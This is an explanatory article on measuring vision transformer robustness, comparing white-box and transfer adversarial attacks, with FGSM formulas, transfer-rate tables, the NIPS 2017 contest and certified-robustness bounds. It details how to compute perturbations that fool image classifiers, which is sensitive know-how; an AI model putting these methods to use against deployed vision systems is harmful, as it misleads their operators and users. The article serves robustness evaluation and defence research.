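# Transfer attacks and white-box attacks as tests of vision transformer robustness

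## Vision transformers, adversarial examples and the two kinds of attack

The same vision transformer can misclassify every test image under a white-box attack, which uses the model's own weights to compute small harmful changes to the images, and still classify most images correctly when the changes are computed from another model. A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into patches and relating the patches to one another. Like other image classifiers, it can be fooled by altered images that look unchanged to a person. Two groups independently found an effective way to compute such images in 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

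Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran both kinds of test on a large transformer that classifies ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model classified 85.4% of unaltered images correctly. Four of the six white-box attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the other two reduced it to 29.8% and 8.4%. When the researchers instead computed altered images on a convolutional network, the older kind of image model, the transformer got only 11.8% of them wrong. The two results are compatible because the white-box attacks used the transformer's own weights, while the transferred images were computed from the convolutional network's weights.

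### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. By convention, a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how large the change may be. Most work on vision transformers applies this limit to each pixel value separately, so no value may change by more than ε. This is a limit on the L-infinity norm of the changes, which is the size of the largest one.

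An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually give the budget as a fraction of that range. A budget of 1/255 lets an attack change a value of 120 to anything from 119 to 121, a budget of 4/255 to anything from 116 to 124, and a budget of 16/255 to anything from 104 to 136, which is about 6% of the full range in either direction. Some papers use decimals instead, such as Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet budget of 0.062, which is approximately 16/255. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) went down to 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit file to store.

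Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, so a reported figure has to state both. Shao and colleagues attacked a mid-sized transformer with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard multi-step white-box attack, and found a robust accuracy of 48.9% at a budget of 0.001, 14.6% at 0.003 and 0.9% at 0.01. With AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, robust accuracy at 0.001 was only 39.8%. The result also depends on which images are counted. Mahmood and colleagues start only from images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a model can score 100% regardless of its accuracy on clean images.

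### How a vision transformer works

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed the transformer, a network built for text, as little as they could. A text transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word that the network represents as a vector, or list of numbers. ViT's tokens are square patches of an image. Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. For a 224 by 224 image and 16-pixel patches, N is 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these into the token's vector, and the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the patch was in the image.

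The model places a class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token corresponds to no patch and starts out identical for every image. Each layer adds information from the patches to it, and the model classifies the image using only the token's state after the last layer. A changed pixel can therefore alter the classification only by changing that final state.

What carries information from one token to another is self-attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula:

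Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer computes three vectors from every token, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token by learned matrices. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked, one row per token. QKᵀ is a table of dot products, one for each pair of tokens, and an entry is large when one token's query points in a similar direction to another token's key. The layer divides the table by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, and the softmax converts each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V gives every token a weighted average of all the value vectors. For example, if there are three tokens and one token's row is 2, 1 and 0 after the division, the softmax weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the layer averages the three value vectors using those weights.

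The division by √d matters for attacks because it helps preserve the gradients they need. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and a softmax given large numbers puts nearly all its weight on one token and has gradients close to zero. Mahmood and colleagues included one attack specifically to check the attention layers for gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are too small or too inaccurate to guide an attack.

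A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels each, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. After one layer, each output depends only on its immediate neighbourhood, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, a CNN has this local structure built into every layer, while a ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. In their trained ViTs, some attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer) already drew on most of the image in the lowest layers, while others stayed local.

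PGD attacks on ViTs and CNNs also look different. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) plotted the perturbations in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Those for ViTs lined up with the patch borders, while those for CNNs were more scattered. This difference is consistent with poor transfer between the designs but doesn't by itself explain it.

### The model families

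ViT model names give the model's size and patch width. ViT-L/16 is the Large version with 16-pixel patches (24 layers, 307 million parameters), and ViT-B/16 is the Base version (12 layers, 86 million). Two other common transformer families are DeiT and Swin. DeiT, from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), keeps the ViT-B architecture but changes the training to need less data. One variant has an extra token through which it learns from a second network, and a CNN worked better than a transformer as that second network. Swin, from *Swin Transformer* (2021), restricts self-attention to small windows of the image and shifts the windows so that neighbouring ones can exchange information.

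Among the CNNs, the usual baseline is the ResNet of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each block of layers in a ResNet computes a correction to its own input, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable. BiT, from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, consists of ResNets trained first on very large labelled datasets and then fine-tuned on the task at hand, much as ViTs are. (The "transfer" in that title refers to reusing what a network has learned, not to transfer attacks.) ConvNeXt, from *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), is a ResNet modified step by step to resemble Swin, without adding any attention. Because Swin is a transformer with a local restriction and ConvNeXt is a CNN with a transformer's proportions, a comparison of "transformers" with "CNNs" depends a good deal on which models represent each group.

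### The gradient with respect to the input

Training a network means measuring its error with a number, the loss, and adjusting the weights so that the loss falls. An attack keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if the pixels changed. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, a list with one number for every colour value in the image, which makes 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 picture. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network, also computes this list.

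Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss for the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel value then moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. With a budget of 4/255 and an image of just three values, the calculation might go like this:

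| Pixel value | Gradient, per grey level | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.020 | +1 | 104 | 104 |
| 254 | +0.010 | +1 | 258 | 255 |
| 30 | −0.050 | −1 | 26 | 26 |

Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so the attack clips 258 back to 255, a routine step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by 4 × 0.020 + 1 × 0.010 + 4 × 0.050 = 0.29. FGSM gives the second and third pixels the same allowance, even though the third has five times the gradient. This is right under an L-infinity budget because moving one pixel does not reduce how far another can move, so each should move to its limit.

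Small changes to a few pixels have little effect, but they add up across a whole image. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an attack that changes each input by ε shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed. For a 224 by 224 RGB image and ε = 1/255, εn is about 590, so the attack would shift the output by nearly 6 if the weights averaged only 0.01 in magnitude. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects mostly cancel out.

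Real networks are not linear, so a single straight step often fails to fool them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each works far better. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 at 16/255 and fooled it on 49.2% of images with FGSM and on 99.6% with a ten-step version.

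### What each attacker knows

FGSM needs a gradient, and the settings differ in whose gradient the attacker can get.

| | White-box | Transfer | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the target's weights | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient used | The target's own | A surrogate's | None, or an estimate from the target's answers |
| Contact with the target while making the example | Unlimited | None | Many trial images |

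The target is the model under test, and a surrogate is another model that the attacker has full access to. A transfer attack is a white-box attack on the surrogate, followed by an attempt to use the resulting adversarial examples on the target. Query-based attacks don't need a surrogate. The attacker repeatedly sends trial images to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs, which may include confidence scores (a score-based attack) or only the final label (a decision-based attack). According to NIST, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though Mahmood and colleagues allowed theirs 10,000 per image. Transfer and query-based attacks are both considered black-box attacks.

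In practice, the categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. NIST includes knowledge of the training data in its definition of a white-box attacker, and it has a "gray-box" category for attackers who know, for example, the architecture but not the weights. Some attackers also query the target for labels and train a surrogate on them, which combines a query attack with a transfer attack. The categories describe what an attack may use, so a developer with full access to a model can still test it with transferred examples, and many have.

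### Transfer from a transformer and transfer to one

A transfer attack between a CNN and a vision transformer tests the transformer's robustness only when the adversarial examples are made on the CNN, which serves as the surrogate, and then tried on the transformer. When the roles are reversed, the attack shows how useful the transformer is for attacking other models. Statements that adversarial examples "do not transfer between" transformers and CNNs are common, but they leave out the direction.

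The transfer rate, the share of a surrogate's examples that the target gets wrong, can differ a lot between the two. Mahmood and colleagues counted it on images that both models had classified correctly beforehand, and took the best of three attacks for each pair. Some of their ImageNet results:

| Transformer and CNN | From the transformer | To the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (512-pixel images) and BiT-R50x1 | 34.3% | 11.8% |
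| ViT-L/16 (512-pixel images) and BiT-R152x4 | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-L/16 (512-pixel images) and ResNet-152 | 23.2% | 26.6% |

(Anyone who consults the paper's own transfer table should read its rows as the surrogates. One passage of the text has rows and columns the wrong way round, but the caption and the worked figures agree.)

Adversarial examples usually transferred better from transformers to other models than in the reverse direction, and Shao and colleagues saw the same tendency with FGSM. The last row shows the opposite, as did every pairing of a transformer with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller. With a perturbation budget of one grey level, examples hardly transferred in either direction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that examples from ViTs lowered ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and examples from ResNets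 lowered ViTs' accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The transfer rate between two models also depends on the attack method. Wang and colleagues computed all their adversarial examples on the same ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on a ViT. FGSM fooled the ViT on 11.9% of images. The ten-step version, which was nearly perfect against the ResNet-50 itself, fooled the ViT on only 7.5%, while GRA, a method designed for transfer, reached 46.3%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which also starts from a ResNet-50 but searches for image changes in the latent space of a generative model, reports 71.3% against ViT-B/16, 21.8 points more than the best earlier method it compared.

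## Why researchers relied on transferred examples

Researchers had reasons to measure robustness with transferred examples, even though a score that changes this much with the attack method looks like a poor measure. Most of these reasons predate the vision transformer, and some are stronger than others.

### Attackers rarely have the weights

A company that sells image classification online doesn't release its model's weights, so an attacker has to work without them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who doesn't know the type of model behind a remote service, its parameters or its training data. The attacker instead trains a substitute model on the service's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that, after 800 queries to train the substitute, this attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon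 and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google.

Later papers used this to argue that transfer attacks are the more realistic test. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, call the white-box attacker unrealistic for deployed systems and expect real attackers to use transfer attacks. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, dismiss attacks that query the target repeatedly as impractical in most real settings. But 800 queries is not many, so such attacks may be practical if the operator doesn't limit or monitor queries.

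The realism argument is sound for a service whose weights stay secret, but weaker for many vision transformers, because their operators start from public weights. For example, Li and colleagues downloaded six pretrained models for their own experiment, froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new final classifier for each task. An attacker who guessed which pretrained model the operator had used would have nearly the whole model, and the attack would be close to white-box.

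Others object that even the black-box attacker is unrealistic. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that training a substitute for a very large model takes enormous amounts of data and computation. It estimates that only a handful of companies could imitate the language model GPT-3, and that they would be easy to trace. This objection applies to attackers who copy the target, but not to those who download some other classifier and transfer examples from it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports that generic surrogates of this kind had also worked against undefended models.

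### One set of images for many models

A tester can compute a set of adversarial images once and reuse it on any number of models, whereas a white-box attack has to be run again for each model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, in which the organisers ran 156 attacks once each and tested the resulting images on 107 defences. The winning attack took a median of 423 seconds per 100 images, or about six hours for the 5,000 test images on one machine. Running this one attack separately against every defence would have taken about 26 days.

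Saving computation is a weak reason to rely on transferred examples when testing only a few models. Shao and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps on 1,000 images, which takes 40,000 gradient computations per model. A single pass over ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million images takes about 30 times as many, and training makes many passes. Transfer testing can even take more computation than a white-box attack. Mahmood and colleagues trained independent copies of their smaller models to serve as surrogates, but skipped this on ImageNet because the training would have taken too much computation.

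### Defences that give no gradient

Some defences process the image before passing it to the classifier, for instance by reducing the precision of the pixel values. Such a step may have no useful derivative, which FGSM and PGD need to construct adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues suggest training a differentiable substitute and transferring examples from it. A common shortcut was to use the undefended classifier as the substitute.

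Uesato and colleagues explain why the shortcut misleads. The tester computes adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then tries them on the full system, which applies a processing step before the classifier. If the processing step disrupts those examples, the system looks robust, even though it may have many adversarial examples of its own that the test never searches for. One of their models lost almost no accuracy on transferred examples, but a direct search reduced its accuracy to 0%.

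They ran that search with SPSA, a method that needs no gradient from the model. It nudges the pixels in random directions, records how the output changes and uses those changes to estimate which way to move the pixels. A defence without gradients is therefore a reason to change the direct attack rather than replace it with transferred examples. An ordinary vision transformer doesn't have this problem, because every step from pixels to class scores is differentiable, though the computed gradients may still be inaccurate.

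### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain organised the 2017 contest because researchers were testing their defences against attacks they had prepared themselves. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that a defence that passes such a test may still fail against an attack its proposer didn't anticipate. Attacks from independent teams with an incentive to win would be a better test, though they wouldn't prove a defence robust.

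Teams could submit defences, attacks that aimed for any wrong label, or attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label. An attack program received images and a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, and had to return altered images without any contact with the defences. The contest was therefore a transfer test by design. A defence's score was its average accuracy over the images from all the attacks. Afterwards the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

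| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline with ensemble adversarial training | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average makes the defences look stronger than they were because it includes many weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks, 65 aimed for a specific label, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker than the rest. No defence kept more than 53.6% accuracy against its most damaging attack, and even that figure covers only the submitted attacks.

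TSAIL's defence was a network that removes perturbations before classification. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained it on images from 14 kinds of attack, most of them multi-step attacks on several models at once. The team also won both attack tracks with a multi-step attack on several models. Uesato and colleagues later tested the denoising method on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, half the smallest budget in the contest. Its accuracy was 75% under the original style of evaluation and 0% under their direct search.

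### Ensemble adversarial training

The history of the baseline in the last row shows what a transfer result can and cannot support. Adversarial training means adding adversarial examples to a model's training data. To keep the computation manageable on ImageNet, researchers had generated these examples with one-step attacks similar to FGSM. When trained this way, a CNN called Inception v3 resisted one-step white-box attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step examples transferred poorly between models, so its developers concluded that it would also resist black-box attackers.

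*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a white-box attack can be weaker than a transferred one. A one-step white-box attack with a budget of 16/256 gave a defended model an error rate of 26.6%. Computing the same attack on a different, undefended CNN and transferring it gave an error rate of 36.3%. The transferred attack used less information about the defended model, so it should not have done better if that model's own gradients were a good guide for the attack.

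Tramèr and colleagues explain that this training minimizes the model's loss on adversarial examples that its own gradients help to produce. The loss can fall because the model becomes robust, or because the loss curves so sharply around each training image that the gradient points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces weak examples. They found the second problem in Inception v3, whose error rate rose to 64.8% when they took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient.

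Ensemble adversarial training removes the model's influence over part of its training data. In each batch, the adversarial examples come either from the model in training or from one of several fixed, pretrained networks, whose gradients the model cannot spoil. Tramèr and colleagues tested the results with attacks transferred from three CNNs that had played no part in the training. Under the most damaging of these attacks, the error rates for one architecture, Inception ResNet v2, were:

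| Training | Error on clean images | Error under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial, own examples only | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

On this evidence, they claimed strong robustness to black-box attacks. They also proved a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, provided these are not "much stronger", on average, than the ones in training. They made no such claim about white-box attacks, and they reported that multi-step and random-step white-box attacks produced error rates similar to those of the earlier Inception model.

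The Inception ResNet v2 model then served as a baseline in the contest. It came first of 70 in the first development round, with a score of 95.3%, and the team published its weights, so attackers could compute examples on it directly. In the final round it averaged 77.3%, and one attack reduced its score to 1.9%. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) confirms that the winning attack used the model as one of its eight surrogates. Attacks had also improved in general between rounds, so publication may not explain the whole fall in the average, but the 1.9% very probably resulted from an attack on the published weights.

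Later assessments differ according to the attacker they have in mind. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the random-step attack still gets around ensemble adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues consider much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory, but they count ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attacks. The contest gives them some support, because the Moraes defence, which had the best worst-case score, made random changes to the image and then passed it to the published model.

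### The vision transformer studies of 2021

All the ImageNet networks in this history were convolutional. When vision transformers began to match them, researchers wanted to know whether the new design had the same weaknesses. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give this as their motive, writing that features such as the non-overlapping patches "lead one to wonder whether these networks are as robust". Transfer rates are well suited to testing whether the two designs share weaknesses. As Mahmood and colleagues point out, if examples computed on a CNN also fool a transformer, the two models share a vulnerability. Of all the reasons for transfer testing, this is the one where the test comes closest to measuring what researchers want to know. But a transfer rate describes a pair of models under a particular attack, so it isn't enough to judge the robustness of either model alone.

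Two further studies from the same year took up the question. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also attacked the models with queries. All five studies ran white-box attacks as well as transfer attacks:

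| Study | White-box attacks | Conclusion about vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | Six, including PGD | No more secure than CNNs against white-box attacks; low transfer might be useful for defence |
| Shao and colleagues | PGD and AutoAttack | More robust than CNNs in both settings |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | FGSM and PGD | At least as robust as ResNets, given enough pretraining data |
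| Benz and colleagues | FGSM, PGD and two others | More robust than CNNs overall |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | FGSM, PGD and several others | More robust than CNNs |

Researchers knew about the white-box test, but they drew the wrong inference from the transfer test. Benz and colleagues write beside their transfer results that a model with a lower attack success rate "is considered to be more robust". They use the same rule for white-box attacks, where it makes more sense because each model faces an attack computed on itself. In a transfer test, the success rate also depends on the surrogate. In their data, ViT-B/16 misclassified between 15% and 18% of the images computed on ResNets and 90.9% of those computed on ViT-L/16, with the same attack and budget.

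Mahmood and colleagues proposed combining a transformer with a CNN, since an example that fools one often fails to fool the other. They then designed a white-box attack that defeated the combination, and claimed it was robust only against black-box attackers.

Naseer and colleagues asked whether low transfer rates came from the models or from the attacks. They studied transfer from transformers, but the question applies in both directions. Standard attacks had used only the class token from the last layer. When they also attacked the class tokens from earlier layers, the examples transferred much better, so they attributed the low rates to the attacks.

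Researchers still treated low transfer as robustness. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced a "receivability" score, which combines the transfer rates from all the other models to the one under test and excludes the attack computed on the tested model itself. They treat a low score as a sign of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the ViT scored 0.30, and the two ResNets averaged 0.96.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), Jain and Dutta cite Bhojanapalli, Mahmood, Shao and their co-authors for the view that lower transfer implied that transformers were more robust than CNNs. They contrast this with a 2021 paper by Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie, which found transformers no more robust under strong attacks such as AutoAttack once the CNNs used GELU, an activation function common in transformers. This summary is a little unfair to the earlier work,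 because Mahmood and colleagues had explicitly denied any white-box advantage, and Shao and colleagues had based their claim on AutoAttack as well as on transfer. The result from Bai and co-authors also doesn't contradict the low transfer rates, since a CNN and a transformer can be equally easy to attack directly and still fail on different images.

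## What a failed attack proves about a model

A robust accuracy figure describes a model and an attack together. Someone deciding whether to trust the model usually wants a figure for the model alone: the share of images for which no change within the budget causes an error. This share is the model's true robust accuracy. For a classifier f, a budget ε and test images x with correct labels y, it is

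R(ε) = share of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the L-infinity norm of the change. Making no change at all is also within the budget, so an image that the model gets wrong to begin with never counts as robust.

R is hard to compute because it depends on every allowed change to an image. At a budget of 1/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image can go down one level, stay the same or go up one level. That gives 3^150,528 candidate images, a number with almost 72,000 digits. Testing a random sample of them can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, and calculates that a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Testers therefore use attacks, which search for failures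 deliberately.

### Every attack gives an upper bound

An attack tries a limited number of changes and settles on one altered version of each image. If the model gets that version wrong, the tester has a counterexample, and the image cannot count towards R whatever other attacks might do. If the model gets it right, the tester has learned very little about the other candidates. Images with no adversarial examples survive every attack, but so do images whose adversarial examples the attack missed. Writing R_A for the robust accuracy under attack A, this means that

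R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε)

The inequality holds for white-box, transfer and query attacks, and even for random noise, though how far the result tends to be above R depends on the attack. The inequality is also why white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the other way around, as Carlini and colleagues put it. If an image has no adversarial examples, an attacker with less information cannot find one.

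Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts an image as robust only when it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 of a set of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%, but only 30 images survive both, so the model's true robust accuracy on the set is at most 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count, although they note that the single most damaging attack often gives nearly the same figure. Adding an attack can never raise the combined figure, so a white-box test can safely include transferred examples. A near copy of an attack already in the set will lower the figure little, if at all.

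Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, so a result of 60% means the true value for the images tested could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A result of 0% is exact for those images because accuracy cannot be negative.

### Certificates give a lower bound

A tester needs a proof to show that R is at least some value. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the model's prediction for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, and it is a lower bound on R for the same model, norm and budget. The methods that scale to large networks are conservative and can fail to certify a robust image, so a failed certificate, like a failed attack, does not establish whether the image is robust.

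The best-known method for large image models is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classify them all and return the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the answer provably stays the same for every change with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

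r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 97.7% and p₂ = 2.3%, Φ⁻¹ gives 2 and −2, so r = 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, with two classes, the winning share falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.25 reduces it from 97.7% to 84.1%, and a change of size 0.5 reduces it to 50%.

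This argument doesn't depend on what is inside the classifier, so it applies to transformers as well as CNNs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 using a CNN. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and classifying the result with BEiT, a pretrained transformer.

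These certificates don't settle the robustness of an ordinary vision transformer, for two reasons. One is that they cover the whole voting system, which classified 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image in the 2022 experiment. The transformer inside gets no guarantee when someone uses it alone. (Even for the voting system the guarantee holds only with high probability, because p₁ and p₂ are estimates from samples.)

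The other reason is that the certificate is measured in the L2 norm and has to be converted to L-infinity. Moving all d colour values by ε produces a change with an L2 norm of ε√d, and √d is about 388 for a 224 by 224 image. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity budget of only 0.5/388, or about a third of one grey level. A budget of 4/255 would need a radius of about 6.1, and the 2022 system certifies only 13.1% of images even at a radius of 3. Blum, Dick and colleagues prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that dividing by √d is close to the best smoothing can do if it has to work for every possible classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes conversion from L2 as the state of the art for L-infinity certificates.

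Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant instead of voting. This is a number K such that the model's output changes by at most K times the size of the change to the input. With two classes, if the output is a distance m from the decision threshold, no change smaller than m/K can alter the prediction. Self-attention makes K hard to control. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of certificate to models with one to two billion parameters, but replaced attention with simple shifts of the features between neighbouring positions. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the attention layers and added noise immediately after the patch embedding, a linear layer whose K they could fix. When they added the noise after the first attention block instead, accuracy stayed the same at every noise level,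 but they could certify nothing because they had no bound on how much a change in the pixels could change the values at that point.

None of this gives a useful lower bound for a standard ViT at 4/255. Testers have only the upper bounds from attacks for that model, so it matters a great deal how tight those bounds are.

### Why transfer usually gives a looser bound

A short calculation shows what an attacker loses by using another model's gradient. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all colour values. The white-box sign step, FGSM, sets each δᵢ to ε · sign(gᵢ). Every term is then positive, and leaving clipping aside, the rise is

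white-box gain = ε · Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. No other change within the budget does better to first order.

A transfer attacker uses the signs of the surrogate's gradient instead. Where they agree with the signs of g, the term is still +ε|gᵢ|. Where they disagree, it becomes −ε|gᵢ|, because the attack moves that value in the direction that helps the target. Let a be the share of ‖g‖₁ that lies on values where the signs agree. Then

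transfer gain = ε · (a − (1 − a)) · ‖g‖₁ = ε(2a − 1)‖g‖₁

The share has to be weighted by magnitude. In the three-value FGSM example, g was +0.020, +0.010 and −0.050, so ‖g‖₁ = 0.080. If a surrogate gets only the first two signs right, a is 0.030/0.080 = 0.375 and the target's loss falls. If it gets only the third sign right, a is 0.050/0.080 = 0.625 and the loss rises.

| Agreement a | Share of the white-box gain | Budget needed to match a white-box step at 1/255 |
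|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 1/255 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 2/255 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 10/255 |
| 0.50 | 0% | No budget is enough |
| 0.45 | −10% | No budget is enough |

Random signs give a ≈ 0.5. At a = 0.55, the surrogate is better than chance, but the attack has only a tenth of the white-box effect. To first order, a transfer test at 16/255 is then no stronger than a white-box test at 1.6/255.

This is the L-infinity version of a result from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018). *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* showed that under an L2 budget, the ratio of transfer gain to white-box gain is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it can't exceed 1. The paper tested the idea on handwritten digits and Android malware, with models such as support vector machines and small neural networks. On the digits, pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had transfer error rates closer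 to their white-box error rates. These models are much simpler than a vision transformer, so the experiments support the principle but don't show how well it predicts transfer from a ResNet to a ViT.

In the formula, ‖g‖₁ is a property of the target, but a also depends on the surrogate. A small transfer gain could therefore mean that the target has small gradients or that the surrogate was a poor match.

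Real loss functions are curved, so the calculation is only a guide at larger budgets. The curvature generally favours the white-box attacker, who can take small steps and recompute g after each one. A transfer attacker can recompute only the surrogate's gradient, and extra steps may fit the example more closely to the surrogate's peculiarities. This would explain why Wang and colleagues' ten-step attack, computed on a ResNet-50, did far better than FGSM on that model but worse than FGSM on the ViT. Uesato and colleagues point out that even an unlimited search on the surrogate may not produce an example that fools the target.

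Curvature can also favor the transfer attack. If the target's own gradient is misleading near the image, a surrogate with a smoother loss may produce a more effective perturbation, as in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues where a transferred one-step attack beat the white-box version. In such cases the transfer attack gives the tighter bound on robustness, and the white-box attack needs repair.

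### The gap for ViT-L/16

A transfer attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, but that bound can be loose. Mahmood and colleagues tested the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 on adversarial examples made on BiT-R50x1, and 11.8% of them fooled it. This showed only that the model's true robust accuracy was at most 88.2%. White-box attacks with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Both bounds are valid, but one is exact and the other is 88 points too high. The sample size makes little difference, because when none of 1,000 images survive, the usual 95% upper limit on survival in the wider population of images is about 0.3%. Mahmood and colleagues also didn't pick a weak attack, since 11.8% was the highest success rate from three methods. Changing the surrogate had a much larger effect. Examples from the 224-pixel version of ViT-L/16 reduced survival to 35.5% with the same target and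 budget.

### Obscurity

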